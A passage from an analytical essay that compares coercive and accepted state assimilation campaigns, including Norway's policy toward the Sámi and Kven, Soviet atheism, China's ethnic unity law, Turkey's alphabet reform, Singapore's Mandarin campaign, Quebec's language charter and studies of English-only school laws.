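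In the 1840s newspaper editors, some clergymen and members of the Storting began to argue that Sámi and Kven were primitive languages, and that it was dangerous to have a "foreign" population along the new northern borders. The Storting's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Sannhet og forsoning* (2024), which summarises the findings of Norway's own truth commission, traces what followed through a series of rather dry administrative acts:

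- In 1851 the Storting created the Finn Fund to pay for the policy.
- In 1862 teachers received their first instruction for "transitional districts", where officials expected pupils to change their everyday language as well as learn Norwegian.
- An instruction of 1898 made Norwegian the language of every subject, including religion. Teachers could use Sámi or Kven only as an aid, and were to encourage Norwegian among parents outside school hours.
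- A law of 1902 on the sale of land in Finnmark, the northernmost county, favoured settlers who could speak, read and write Norwegian and used it daily.
- In 1904 the state ended the free places at the Tromsø teachers' college for students who were going to work in mixed-language districts. After that, the college no longer produced teachers who knew Sámi or Kven.
- In 1905 the first two state boarding schools opened near the Russian border. By 1940 nearly 50 boarding schools were operating in the far north.
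- In 1936 the Storting stopped teachers from using Kven even as an aid, because it regarded the Kven as immigrants.

Nothing on this list made it a crime to speak Sámi at home, but many of those who applied the rules went further than the rules required. Hlebowicz (2024), in *Introductory analysis of the report of The Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, writes that many schools forbade children to speak Sámi even between lessons, and that those who did could face physical punishment. Between 1860 and 1883, the Storting also paid to place Sámi children from Røros, in central Norway, with Norwegian foster parents, with the declared goal of making them fully Norwegian.

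The land law is harder to assess. Hlebowicz says the Sámi and Kven could never have met its conditions. According to the Storting's account, however, officials seem to have applied it leniently, and most of the applications they refused were for land set aside for other uses, such as reindeer pasture. That account draws on the commission's much larger study and is probably more accurate. The law also affected people who got their land, because registered farms were supposed to have Norwegian names and some families took the farm's name as their own. Sámi and Kven found the language clause humiliating and protested against it, but it stayed in force until the 1960s.

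The Sámi could vote, and in 1906 they helped elect Isak Saba, a teacher who wanted to reverse Norway's assimilation policy. He made no progress in his six years in the Storting because nearly all the other members supported the policy. A small minority can have full political rights and still have no say in a matter that affects it more than anyone else.

The shift to Norwegian was slow. A school commission in the 1920s found that teachers still used Sámi and Kven quite widely as teaching aids, despite sixty years of instructions not to. Along the coast of Finnmark, families turned to Norwegian in large numbers only after 1945, and nobody can say how far the policy caused this. War had emptied and burned the region, and the new welfare state was drawing people into Norwegian-speaking institutions, though it was not designed to change their language. In Lofoten and Vesterålen, further south,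 people had switched to Norwegian early in the nineteenth century, before the policy existed. North Sámi is now endangered, and Kven, Lule Sámi and South Sámi are seriously endangered.

The policy also ended gradually. A 1959 school law allowed teaching in Sámi again, and in 1963 the Storting accepted a committee's proposals for a new policy. But outside inner Finnmark, schools and officials carried on much as before until the mid-1980s. The last residential school for Sámi children closed in 1996, according to *Conceptualizing the legitimacy of non-transitional truth commissions*.

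In 2018 Norway's parliament, the Storting, appointed a commission of inquiry, which reported in June 2023 that the state had committed an injustice against the Sámi, the Kven and the Forest Finns (International Law Observer, *The Norwegian Truth and Reconciliation Commission's Report*). On 12 November 2024 the Storting apologised for the active part its predecessors had played. *The beginning of Norway's reconciliation process* (Andersen, Dankertsen and Habbestad, 2024) describes the apology as the first of 17 decisions passed that day, nine of them about language. The Progress Party voted against all 17 and saw no need to apologise for something that happened so long ago. Other members complained that the decisions left out land, fishing and reindeer herding. The president of the Sámi Parliament welcomed the apology but wrote in Arctic Circle's *Reclaiming Truth* that apologies alone do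 not repair broken trust.

### The Soviet campaign against religion

The Soviet campaign was more violent than either of these, and its main target was the faith of the majority. In 1918 Lenin's government confiscated church property and ended religious teaching in schools. From 1925 a mass organisation, later called the League of Militant Atheists, spread atheism through lectures, newspapers and museums. A 1929 law confined religious groups to worship in registered buildings and banned them from running charities or teaching children. The Russian Orthodox Church had about 50,000 churches before the revolution, and by 1939 only a few hundred were open. The authorities also closed mosques, synagogues and Buddhist monasteries. In 1937 and 1938 the police shot tens of thousands of clergy and active believers, usually on charges of counter-revolution.

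Soviet officials believed that only some old people were still religious, and in January 1937 they tested this by asking about belief in the national census. After twenty years of church closures and atheist teaching, 55.3 million of the 97.5 million people aged 16 or over who answered, or 57%, said they were believers. The true figure may well have been higher, since admitting belief to a state official was dangerous, although some people hoped that a large count would get their churches reopened.

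The government suppressed the census, arrested the officials responsible and executed several of them. According to *The Lost Census*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Pravda* announced that the census had grossly violated the principles of statistics. The findings on religion were only part of the problem for the government, because the census had also counted 162 million people when official claims required at least 170 million, and the shortfall pointed to famine. The next census, in 1939, did not ask about belief.

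Stalin eased the pressure on religion during the Second World War, and Khrushchev renewed it from 1958, closing thousands of churches. From 1964 universities had to teach a course in scientific atheism. Klimova and Molostova describe how Soviet sociologists between 1960 and 1989 had to measure how religious the population was and propose ways of making people atheists. A villager answering their questions had good reason to be careful, so surveys from those years are weak evidence that belief had declined.

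The campaign collapsed with the state that ran it. A 1990 Soviet law restored freedom of conscience, and in 1996 President Yeltsin formally condemned the terror against clergy and believers of every faith. In international surveys, the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, but the share who went to services at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. Most of these new Orthodox Christians had evidently reclaimed the identity without becoming regular churchgoers. Attendance is also very low in Scandinavia, where nobody closed the churches, so Russia's low attendance is weak evidence that the campaign broke the habit of churchgoing for good.

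### China's schools and its ethnic unity law

Many schools in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, taught most subjects in Mongolian until 2020. Late that August, days before term started, the regional government announced that these schools would begin using national textbooks in Mandarin for language and literature. Politics would follow in 2021 and history in 2022. Parents kept their children at home and crowds gathered outside schools. Police published photographs of protesters and offered rewards for identifying them, and officials threatened to dismiss public employees who did not send their children back. The government told the protesters that other subjects, and the lessons in Mongolian itself, would not change.

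China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, and it has been in force since 1 July. According to the Human Rights Foundation (2026), a campaign group, the law requires education in Mandarin from preschool to the end of high school. JURIST's *China passes 'ethnic unity' law critics say threatens minority rights* (2026) reports that it also obliges government bodies, schools, companies and social organisations to promote a strong sense of belonging to the Chinese nation. The law passed by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, but the congress has never voted down a bill from the leadership, so the result is weak evidence of what China's 125 million minority citizens want.

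The government argues that a shared identity benefits everyone. According to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), the law is meant to increase cohesion and common prosperity among the country's 56 ethnic groups as China modernises. China Daily's *China defends ethnic unity law against foreign criticism* (2026) reports that Bayanqolu, who heads the legislature's ethnic affairs committee, rejected the charge of assimilation and called it interference in China's internal affairs.

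By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation* argues that the law backs a vague principle with coercive mechanisms, aimed above all at peoples with a strong identity of their own, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans and Mongols. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's New Ethnic Unity Law* (2026) describes it as a decisive turn away from the older policy of ethnic autonomy. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026) argues that it violates China's constitution and the international conventions on racial discrimination and the rights of the child.

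These critics are all outside the Chinese government's control, and some of them campaign against it. But some of the evidence comes from the legislature. *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (Wei, 2026) sets the law's drafts side by side, and they open by describing China's peoples as linked by blood and culture and sharing the same beliefs. A state that only wanted its citizens to have a common language would not need to add that they share beliefs. The law has been in force for only five months, so it is still uncertain how officials will apply it.

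### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Canada | Norway | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did those affected have a say? | No | They could vote, but always lost | No | Only through a legislature that does not refuse |
| Was refusal punished? | Yes, by warrant and strap | Sometimes, mainly at school | Yes, up to death | Yes in Inner Mongolia in 2020 |
| Was the aim declared? | Yes, in Parliament | Mostly | Yes | Unity is declared, assimilation denied |
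| Were children removed? | Yes, about a third at one point | Some, to boarding schools and foster homes | Not as a rule | In some regions, to boarding schools |
| Was the old practice banned? | Yes, in schools and ceremonies | Restricted at school, legal at home | Most public practice was | Replaced in some school subjects |
| Did one group act on another? | Yes | Yes | A party acted on the whole population | Yes, though the state speaks of one nation |
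| Could it be stopped or reversed? | Not by parents until about 1970 | Formally ended by 1963, with lasting language loss | Only when the state weakened | Not by those affected |

The entry on boarding schools in China mainly concerns Tibet. In 2023, three United Nations experts said that about a million Tibetan children were in a boarding system that appeared designed to assimilate them. China replied that boarding is voluntary and suits a thinly populated region.

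Acting openly did very little to protect these campaigns from later being judged coercive. Macdonald told Parliament that he meant to separate children from their parents' influence, and the Soviet atheists advertised their campaign. Norway used some hidden measures, but it also debated the policy in the Storting and printed its instructions. The later verdicts fit much better with whether a campaign used punishment and whether one group imposed it on another. The Soviet Union is a partial exception, since most party members came from the population the party was trying to change, but few people think this excuses its campaign.

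### Coercive means and objectionable aims

Each campaign may have been wrong in its methods, its aim, or both. The Soviet campaign against religion was wrong mainly in its methods, which included shooting priests. An atheist may legitimately hope that everyone will one day give up religion, and may write books to bring that about. If the Soviet government had only printed such books, liberals would have accused it of taking sides, which is a much less serious charge.

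Canada's aims were mixed. An 1878 memorandum to Macdonald proposed teaching Aboriginal people farming and trades so that they could support themselves, an aim few would object to. The memorandum also included the aim of "their final absorption into the general community". In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official responsible, said the object was to continue until not a single Indian remained unabsorbed. One people was deciding that another should cease to exist, which would have been unacceptable even if the schools had been kinder. Taking a six-year-old from a competent family by force is also wrong, even if the only purpose is to teach carpentry.

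The Norwegian policy is the most instructive here because many of its measures look ordinary. Plenty of countries teach in the national language and attach conditions to the sale of public land. These rules were part of an injustice largely because of their purpose, which is on record. The officials who defined the transitional districts did not count it as a success if a child learned Norwegian but still spoke Sámi at home. The state could have added Norwegian without trying to replace Sámi, and it had tried something like that in 1826. The strapping and the boarding schools made the policy worse, but an inquiry could have condemned it without them.

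In China the two sides disagree about the aim. Schools can teach every child good Mandarin and still use Mongolian as a language of instruction, and the government says it wants to protect minority cultures. But it has been replacing Mongolian in literature, politics and history, the subjects that most shape a child's picture of the nation. Mathematics would have been a more obvious place to start if the only concern were jobs.

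### What chosen cases cannot establish

This section includes these four campaigns because people had already judged them coercive, so finding coercion in them is expected. If all four punished refusal, that may be why people condemned them, or nearly every state campaign may have punished refusal, including those that people now admire. Four condemned cases are not enough to tell which is true. That would require campaigns chosen without regard to how they turned out, or at least some that used similar methods but were judged differently.

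Canada modelled its residential schools on the reformatories and industrial schools that Britain and North America built for the children of the urban poor. By 1882 Britain had more than 17,000 children in industrial schools. These schools could be brutal, and authorities could send children there against their parents' wishes. People who remember them condemn them for cruelty to children, not for trying to destroy a people. The removal of children therefore doesn't by itself explain why Canada's schools were judged an attempt to destroy a people.

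The verdicts also depend on who was left to demand them. The Sámi had their own elected parliament by 1989, and it spent years pressing for an inquiry. A Norwegian ministry advised against one in a 2016 internal note, partly because documenting the harm would lead people to expect remedies. The inquiry did not originally cover the Forest Finns, but they were included after they asked, although nobody who learned their language at home is still alive. If a campaign had absorbed a people so completely that their descendants no longer thought of themselves as a people, nobody would have asked for an inquiry, so the list of condemned campaigns probably leaves out some of the most successful ones.

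The values of the people who judge these campaigns also have a history. Norway's commission stated openly that it regarded cultural diversity as enriching the whole of society, a view hardly anyone in the Storting of 1863 would have shared. Later condemnation is stronger evidence than later approval, but it also comes from people whose values were taught by schools and governments, which in this case taught them to value minorities. The commissions' findings of fact, such as who issued which instruction and how many children died, do not depend on the commissioners' values.

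## Case histories of campaigns that won wide acceptance

Identifying which features of the condemned campaigns mattered requires comparing them with accepted ones. Turkey, Singapore and Quebec each changed how millions of people speak or write within a few decades, partly through compulsory schooling, and most people in each place now accept the result. The Turkish government also used force against its minorities in the same years, so its accepted programme can be compared with a coercive one under the same rulers.

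### Turkey's new alphabet and new words

Until 1928 Turks wrote their language in a form of Arabic script, which has too few signs for Turkish vowels. *The Turkish Language Reform* (Lewis, 1999) cites a phrase that could mean either that Mehmed had become a pasha or that Mehmed Pasha had died. Writers had proposed remedies since 1851. Mustafa Kemal (later Atatürk), the republic's founder, also wanted to turn the country towards Europe and away from the Islamic east.

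The commission that drew up a Latin alphabet for Mustafa Kemal in 1928 had heard proposals to phase it in over five or fifteen years, with newspapers printing both scripts at first. Kemal answered that it would happen in three months or not at all, because as long as newspapers kept even half a column in the old letters, everyone would read that half column. On 9 August he presented the new letters to a crowd in an Istanbul park. He then toured the country with a blackboard, and in October the state tested all its officials on the new script. The Grand National Assembly did not pass a law authorising the change until 1 November, and Lewis thinks Kemal wanted to avoid an argument with the deputies. The law banned schoolbooks in the old script immediately and barred publishers from using it after the end of the year. The constitution excluded anyone who could not read and write Turkish from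 the Assembly, so deputies who knew only the old letters had a special reason to learn quickly.

By official figures, literacy in Turkey rose from 9% in 1924 to 65% in 1975. Lewis credits the new alphabet with a large part of this rise, but Turkey also built many schools in those fifty years, and the figures do not separate the two causes. The low starting point helps explain why the new alphabet met so little resistance, since about nine in ten Turks could not read the old one.

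In 1932, Kemal Atatürk founded a society to replace the thousands of Arabic and Persian words in Turkish. Officers, teachers, tax officials and doctors collected words from villagers and sent in 125,988 slips, while scholars searched old texts for more. The society published the results in 1934 before sorting them properly, and a writer who wanted a pure Turkish word for "gift" could choose from 77. One newspaper editor wrote his leading article in the old language, then had a "substitutor" replace the words one by one without looking at the sentences. Atatürk soon admitted that the effort had reached a dead end and let many Arabic words stay if someone could invent a Turkish origin for them.

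The society nevertheless carried on after his death in 1938. *The Turkish Language Reform* reproduces word counts from five newspapers, in which the share of Turkish words rose from 35% in 1931 to 57% in 1946 and 60.5% in 1965. In 1927 Atatürk had spent six days delivering a speech on how the republic came into being. By 1963 young people could no longer follow the original, so an editor put it into newer Turkish, and a further revision came out in the 1980s.

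Lewis calls the Turkish language reform a catastrophic success. He mainly regretted the loss of the plainer Turkish of the 1920s and 1930s, whose words vanished faster than good replacements arrived. The ornate language of the Ottoman court mattered less to him because it was dying anyway. At a lecture in Ankara in 1984, he heard a speaker try three different words for "universal" before the audience settled. Country Studies claims more broadly that the new alphabet cut the next generation off from the Ottoman value system and from religion. That generation certainly could not read the old books, but neither could most of their grandparents.

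### The same state and its minorities

In 1927 about 1.76 million citizens of Turkey, or 13.6%, did not speak Turkish as their language, according to *Oh No! Turkish Jews sing Spanish songs* (Göksel, 2025). Two thirds of them spoke Kurdish. In January 1928 law students in Istanbul began a campaign with the slogan "Citizen, speak Turkish!", and posters soon appeared on ferries and in theatres and restaurants. Several towns had already begun to fine people for speaking other languages in public, and more followed in the 1930s. Police in Mersin, a port with many Arabic and French speakers, made arrests. In a recollection held by Centropa, an archive of Jewish family memories, a consular official in France warned Izak Sarhon that he would be beaten up in Istanbul if he did not speak Turkish.

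Some Turks objected. According to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency dispatch from the time, one Turkish newspaper said that no law made it an offence to refuse to speak Turkish, and argued that threats would produce only superficial results. There was no such national law, but some towns had made it an offence. Many editors and columnists, however, were or would soon be members of parliament, and Göksel shows how they treated language as a test of loyalty. In 1932 the columnist Abidin Daver complained that Jews at a concert in Istanbul had known all the Spanish songs, more than four centuries after Spain expelled their ancestors.

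The state treated the Kurds more harshly. It closed Kurdish schools and publications from 1924, put down a series of revolts, and moved many Kurds to Turkish-speaking districts. A 1983 law in effect banned publishing in Kurdish until parliament repealed it in 1991. The 1928 alphabet law also restricted written Kurdish, which uses q, w and x, letters missing from the Turkish alphabet. The 1928 commission had considered including q, but by one member's account Atatürk rejected it because he disliked how his own name looked spelled with it. As late as 2005, a Turkish court fined twenty people under the 1928 law for carrying New Year placards with q and w on them. The government lifted the restriction in 2013.

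This comparison is unusually informative because the leaders, their goal of one nation with one language, and the schools were the same in both cases. Schools taught Turkish-speaking children their own language in a new alphabet, but they taught Kurdish-speaking children in a foreign language, in a country that punished people for using Kurdish.

### Singapore's Speak Mandarin Campaign

About three quarters of Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and in the 1970s most of them spoke Hokkien, Teochew, Cantonese or another southern Chinese language at home. The government calls these dialects, although a speaker of one often cannot understand another. In the 1957 census, only 0.1% of the Chinese population gave Mandarin as their mother tongue, according to Culturepaedia's *Mandarin in Singapore*. Pupils learned it at school but forgot it.

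When he launched the campaign, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew argued that very few children can manage English, Mandarin and a dialect, so parents must choose between English with Mandarin and English with a dialect (*Address by the Prime Minister Mr Lee Kuan Yew*, 1979). He granted that the choice was emotionally painful. If parents wanted Mandarin, the government would support them by telling officials to speak it to everyone under sixty and by requiring Chinese taxi drivers, bus conductors and street-food sellers to pass an oral test or attend classes. He also published surveys, which found that 88% of the Chinese bus passengers who spoke to a Chinese conductor used a dialect and under 4% used Mandarin. Lee thought the government could change what people spoke on the streets within five years, but said its measures could not change what they spoke at home.

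Dialect programmes disappeared from Singapore's television in 1981 and from its radio at the start of 1983, according to Culturepaedia's *The Speak Mandarin Campaign*. Many older people lost the serials and storytellers they relied on. In the 1980s schools registered Chinese pupils under the Mandarin form of their names, until the ministry gave way to parents' objections. Some former pupils remember paying small fines for speaking Hokkien in class. By 1987 English was the main language of teaching in every school, with Mandarin as a compulsory second language for Chinese pupils.

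The censuses record what Chinese Singaporeans mainly speak at home. The 1980 figures count households and the later ones count individuals, so the comparison with 1980 is approximate.

| Year | Mandarin | Other Chinese languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 13% | about 76% | about 10% |
| 1990 | about 30% | about 50% | about 19% |
| 2000 | 45.1% | about 31% | about 24% |
| 2010 | 47.7% | about 19% | about 33% |
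| 2020 | 40.2% | 11.8% | 47.6% |

The campaign aimed to replace the dialects with Mandarin, and for about thirty years Mandarin gained ground as they declined. After 2010 it began to lose ground to English. Malay Mail (2021) reports that English had overtaken Mandarin in Chinese homes by the 2020 census. SingStat, the national statistics office, found that the share of all residents speaking mainly English at home rose from 32.3% to 48.3% in ten years. Lee's son Lee Hsien Loong, by then prime minister, described how this happens in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at 40th Anniversary of Speak Mandarin Campaign*. Parents had told him that unless they made a deliberate effort to speak Mandarin, the family drifted into English without noticing and found it hard to go back. Hokkien-speaking families had probably drifted into Mandarin in much the same way.

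Lee Kuan Yew still defended the campaign in 2009. In *MM Lee Kuan Yew at Speak Mandarin Campaign's 30th Anniversary Launch* he recalled how haltingly students and workers had spoken Mandarin on television in the 1960s and 1970s, and said it had to be the common language of Chinese Singaporeans. That same month his office had publicly rebuked a linguist who regretted how many languages young Singaporeans no longer spoke. Later that year, however, he admitted that schools had taught Mandarin badly and put many children off it. The most common regret is a private one, that grandparents and grandchildren have no common language in which to talk properly. The state has relaxed its policy a little, and in 2016 public television showed a new drama in Hokkien, partly to explain health schemes to old people who had never learned Mandarin well.

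### Quebec's language charter

French speakers make up about four fifths of Quebec's population but only a fifth of Canada's. In the 1960s they earned less on average than English speakers in the province, and most immigrants sent their children to English schools because English led to better jobs. With the French birth rate falling, many people feared that Montreal would become an English-speaking city. Governments gave parents a free choice of school in 1969 and introduced language tests for children in 1974, but almost nobody was happy with either policy.

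The Parti Québécois, which wanted Quebec to become independent, won the election of November 1976 with 41% of the vote. In August 1977 its majority in the provincial assembly passed the Charter of the French Language. The charter made French the normal language of government, work and business, and required commercial signs to be in French only. Children could attend a publicly funded English school only if a parent had been to an English primary school in Quebec, with exceptions for children already enrolled, their siblings, and some families already living in Quebec. Everyone else had to use French schools or pay for a private school that took no public money. The charter exempted Cree and Inuit schools and let English speakers keep their own school boards, hospitals and universities.

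The restriction on schools applied to the French-speaking majority too. French-speaking parents cannot send their children to public English schools, and in 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by mostly French-speaking families who wanted to. The restriction sharply increased the share of immigrants' children in French schools. About a fifth of pupils whose mother tongue was neither French nor English attended them in 1976, and about nine in ten do now.

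English speakers objected that a government was telling shopkeepers what they could write on their own signs, and that their schools would decline without immigrant pupils. Enrolment in English schools did fall by more than half in a generation, though emigration and smaller families contributed. Many also took the law as a sign that they did not belong. Some of the enforcement was silly, as in 2013, when an inspector objected to the word "pasta" on an Italian restaurant's menu. The head of the language office lost her job in the uproar.

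The courts forced several changes. In 1979 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that only the French text of Quebec's laws was official. In 1984 it ruled that children of Canadians schooled in English in other provinces could attend Quebec's English schools. In 1988 it ruled that Quebec could require French to be the most prominent language on signs but could not ban other languages. The Liberal premier, Robert Bourassa, then kept the ban for outdoor signs by using a clause of the constitution that lets a legislature set aside certain rights for five years at a time. Three of his English-speaking ministers resigned. By 1993 the five years were running out and the United Nations Human Rights Committee had found that the ban breached free expression, so his government allowed other languages as long as French predominated. In 2022 the legislature tightened the law again by capping enrolment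 in English-language colleges, and it used the same clause in advance to protect the amendment from the courts.

Charles Taylor defended the sign law by arguing that it restricted a privilege, not a fundamental right. The Supreme Court and the UN committee disagreed, because both thought shopkeepers' freedom of expression was at stake. But neither objected to protecting French itself, and Kymlicka's limits would lead to roughly the same conclusion.

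### What acceptance consists of

People can accept a campaign by voting for it, by telling a pollster they approve, or by raising no objection. Acceptance can also grow because those who objected have died or moved away. These are very different kinds of evidence, and the three campaigns differ in which kinds show that people accepted them.

Turkey had no competitive national election between the alphabet law and 1946. In May 1950 the Democrat Party defeated Atatürk's party with 53.3% of the vote, and its actions in office are the best available evidence of what voters wanted. Within weeks it let muezzins give the call to prayer in Arabic again, after eighteen years of compulsory Turkish. It ended the language society's subsidy, and in 1952 the Assembly voted by 341 to 32 to restore the older wording of the constitution. The share of Turkish words in newspapers fell back to 51%. The new government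 had every reason to attack Atatürk's cultural programme, yet it kept the Latin alphabet. By 1950, however, every young reader knew only the Latin letters, and a return to the old ones would have been very expensive.

Soldiers restored the society's subsidy after a coup in 1960, and a government working under another military regime put the society under state control in 1983. By then the new words were widely accepted. In *Pure speech and its day of political power*, a review of Lewis's book, Bengisu Rona observes that they had become the language of the younger generation, for whom the reform was a success and not a catastrophic one. Lewis largely agrees, and explains that people do not miss what they have never known. Someone who was twenty in 1928 would have been 75 in 1983. The new words gained acceptance partly because people found them natural and preferred them, and partly because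 those who could have compared them with the old ones died.

Singapore's governing party held every seat in parliament when the campaign began and has won every election since, but no vote has ever been about Mandarin alone. Parents' behavior is more informative, though ambiguous. They changed how they spoke to their children, which takes more effort than answering a survey. But they did so after the government had taken dialects off the air and made school success depend on other languages, so this could be an adaptive preference, formed to fit the options they had left. Few of them would now need the dialects for work even if the broadcasts came back.

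Quebec has the strongest evidence of acceptance, because voters could have ended the policy. The Liberals opposed the language charter in 1977, won power in 1985 with the support of most English speakers, and kept its main provisions, as has every government since. But some people showed their opposition by leaving. Between 1976 and 1981, Quebec had a net loss to other provinces of about 106,000 people whose mother tongue was English. That was an eighth of its English-speaking population and about twice the loss of the previous five years. Some went because companies were moving to Toronto or because they feared independence, but later polls and elections in Quebec left out everyone who had gone, whatever the reason.

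### Accepted and condemned campaigns compared

| Question | Turkey, towards Turkish speakers | Turkey, towards minorities | Singapore | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did those affected have a say? | Not until 1950 | Very little | No separate vote | Yes, though English speakers were outvoted |
| Was refusal punished? | Printing in the old script was | Yes, by fines and arrest | Lightly, at school and through some jobs | Businesses pay fines, private speakers do not |
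| Was the aim declared? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were children removed? | No | Some families were resettled | No | No |
| Was the old practice banned? | Yes, in print and schools | Often, in public | On air, but legal in private | Restricted in schools and on signs |
| Did one group act on another? | Mostly a people on itself | Yes | Mostly a people on itself | Both |
| Could it be stopped or reversed? | The words in part, the script hardly | Only after decades | The broadcasting rules, but few young speakers remain | Yes, and often amended |

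The accepted campaigns share several features that look sinister in the condemned ones. All three governments banned something, and all three used compulsory schooling to change the next generation's language, as Canada and Norway did. Turkey's rulers consulted nobody and moved fast so that nobody could object in time. Singapore's aim resembled Norway's, since Lee wanted Hokkien-speaking children to stop speaking Hokkien, not just to learn Mandarin. So neither compulsory schooling nor the wish to replace a language is enough to make people condemn a campaign.

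None of the three accepted campaigns took children from their parents or severely punished ordinary people for what they said in private. Each also offered most people something useful, such as a script they could learn in weeks, a language shared with other Chinese Singaporeans, or a good job in French. Canada's residential schools, by contrast, promised to teach children a trade but mostly had them do chores such as scrubbing floors.

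With so few campaigns, though, some pattern was likely to appear. If coin tosses decided the answers to a yes-or-no question, the chance that all four condemned campaigns would get one answer and all three accepted campaigns the other would be 1 in 64. With seven independent questions, the chance of at least one such split would be about 1 in 10. Real answers are matters of degree, so anyone sorting them has more room to find a split. The contrast within Turkey deserves more weight than the count across countries, and it points to punishment and one group acting on another as the relevant differences.

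Whether a campaign is a people deciding something about itself can be hard to judge, because the campaign can change which people its audience identifies with. In promoting Singapore's Speak Mandarin Campaign, Lee Kuan Yew addressed his audience as Chinese Singaporeans who happened to speak a dozen dialects. A Hokkien speaker in 1957 might have thought of herself as Hokkien first, and of Mandarin as the language of strangers from the north. Her grandchildren think of themselves as Chinese Singaporeans, so to them the campaign looks like a people deciding something about itself. Turkey's leaders hoped that Kurds would likewise come to see themselves as Turks. Millions did not, and they are the ones who still call Turkey's campaign coercion.

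## Natural experiments on what state campaigns changed

Case histories make it hard to tell how much a campaign changed, because other things happen at the same time, such as the war and the new welfare state in Finnmark. An experimenter would choose at random which villages got the campaign. Governments don't do this, but sometimes they draw a line for their own reasons that divides people almost at random.

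### How a natural experiment isolates a cause

In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident exposes some people to a policy but not others who are otherwise much like them. The two groups may live on opposite sides of a state border, with a law in force on only one side. They may instead differ in birth date, since a new law about schools cannot directly affect someone who left school the year before. If a government introduces a reform province by province, researchers can compare pupils of the same age in provinces that already had the reform and provinces that did not yet have it.

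People on two sides of a border may always have differed, so researchers subtract the earlier difference to estimate what a campaign changed. For example, two American states banned German from their schools in 1919 and two of their neighbours did not. Among German-American men young enough to have been in school under the ban, the rate of volunteering for the army in the Second World War was 9.6 percentage points lower for those from the states with a ban. Among men who had left school before 1919, the gap was already about 2 points. Subtracting that gives a rough estimate of 7 to 8 points for the ban's effect.

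The method, known as difference in differences, assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the ban. If something else affected only the younger men in the two states with a ban, the calculation would wrongly attribute its effect to the ban.

### The ban on German in Indiana and Ohio

*Backlash* (Fouka 2016), the source of these figures, has become the best-known evidence that forced assimilation can strengthen the identity it is meant to remove. Before the First World War, German immigrants and their children made up over a tenth of the American population, and many Americans praised them for fitting in. They had a large network of church schools that taught in German, and some public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis taught in German for half the day. In 1919, after the United States had gone to war with Germany, Indiana and Ohio required all elementary schools, public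 and private, to teach only in English, and specifically banned them from teaching German even as a subject.

Michigan and Kentucky passed no such law, although campaigners in Michigan had pushed for one about as hard as those in Ohio. Fouka used the 1920 census to find 30,987 American-born men with German parents living in counties along the borders between the two pairs of states. She matched 14,593 of them by name, birthplace and birth year to the 1930 or 1940 census, which showed whom they had married and what they had named their children. To measure volunteering, she matched army records from 1940 to 1942 with the 1930 census.

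She scored each first name by how much more common it was among people of German origin than among everyone else. Men who had been of school age under the ban gave their children more German names than one would expect from the other comparisons. The shift was about as large as a father choosing Adelbert over Ted. The ban also made these men 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American and about 7 points less likely to volunteer, a large effect given that only 13% of the younger men volunteered.

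The marriage result is the weakest of the three. Unless Fouka adjusts for the number of German-Americans available to marry, the estimate has the opposite sign. She also checked how easily chance could produce each result by assigning the law to states and age groups at random 10,000 times. An effect at least as large as her actual estimate appeared in 17.6% of these trials for marriage, 1.4% for volunteering and 1.9% for the names of first sons.

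Two other patterns support the findings on names and volunteering. The effect on names was largest for men born between 1907 and 1912, who had spent the most time under the ban before the Supreme Court ended such laws for private schools in 1923. The ban had no clear effect on volunteering among Italian-Americans, who had few schools of their own for it to affect. Worse schooling doesn't explain the results, because the affected men stayed in school slightly longer.

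However, matching removed more than half of the original men from the sample, and four states is a small number to generalise from. It is also unclear what the men were reacting to, because the law both took away lessons in German and signalled to children that their parents' language was unfit for an American school. The American Defense League had put this more crudely in a 1915 pamphlet, arguing that the language of such a people was not fit to teach "clean and pure American boys and girls". A law that dropped German lessons to save money might not have provoked any reaction.

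The reaction also depended on the family. Among men with a German father and a non-German mother, the ban if anything led them to give their children names that were less German, although volunteering fell by about as much as in the main group. For the whole German-American population, Fouka finds no clear assimilation on average, only a wider spread between people with two German parents and people with one. In *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (2023), Fouka sorts the literature into successes, failures and backlash, and lists her own published study among the null results. People who cite the study as proof that bans always backfire claim more than she does.

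### English-only laws in the rest of the country

Other states passed similar laws. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer (2015), in *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed*, compiled them for the whole country. In 1910, about 15% of white children lived under a law requiring all schools, public and private, to teach in English, and by 1920, 47% did. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer compared children across states and over time in the 1910, 1920 and 1930 censuses, then looked for lasting effects in the 1940 census and army records.

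They found that the laws changed very little. Literacy improved slightly among some foreign-born children, mainly those who lived in city centres or whose parents spoke no English. As adults, immigrants who had gone to school under the laws earned no more than others and were no more likely to become citizens or serve in the army. Raising the minimum age for a work permit had much larger effects. It kept children in school and increased their later earnings, and immigrants gained more than natives.

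This result need not contradict Fouka's, because the two studies measured different things. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer looked at immigrants of every origin. Most of them resembled the Italians, on whom Fouka also found no effect, and an average over all groups could easily hide a reaction among Germans. They also counted anyone who served in the army, including draftees, who may have resented the country but had no choice about serving. According to a summary from SIOE, a society of institutional economists, immigrants' children were also already Americanising quickly without the laws, which left the laws little to change.

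The null result is weaker evidence about the effects of strict enforcement, because nobody has good records of how many schools obeyed. States with many immigrants were also more likely to pass these laws, and those states may have differed in other ways that affected how immigrants fared.

### Alsace-Lorraine and Prussia's Polish provinces

After defeating France in 1871, Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. The new border split Lorraine, separating places that had long shared a history. France recovered the annexed territory in 1918, lost it in 1940 and regained it at the end of the war. Each new government tried to remove the previous one's influence. The Nazis, who were the harshest, banned French in public and changed people's names.

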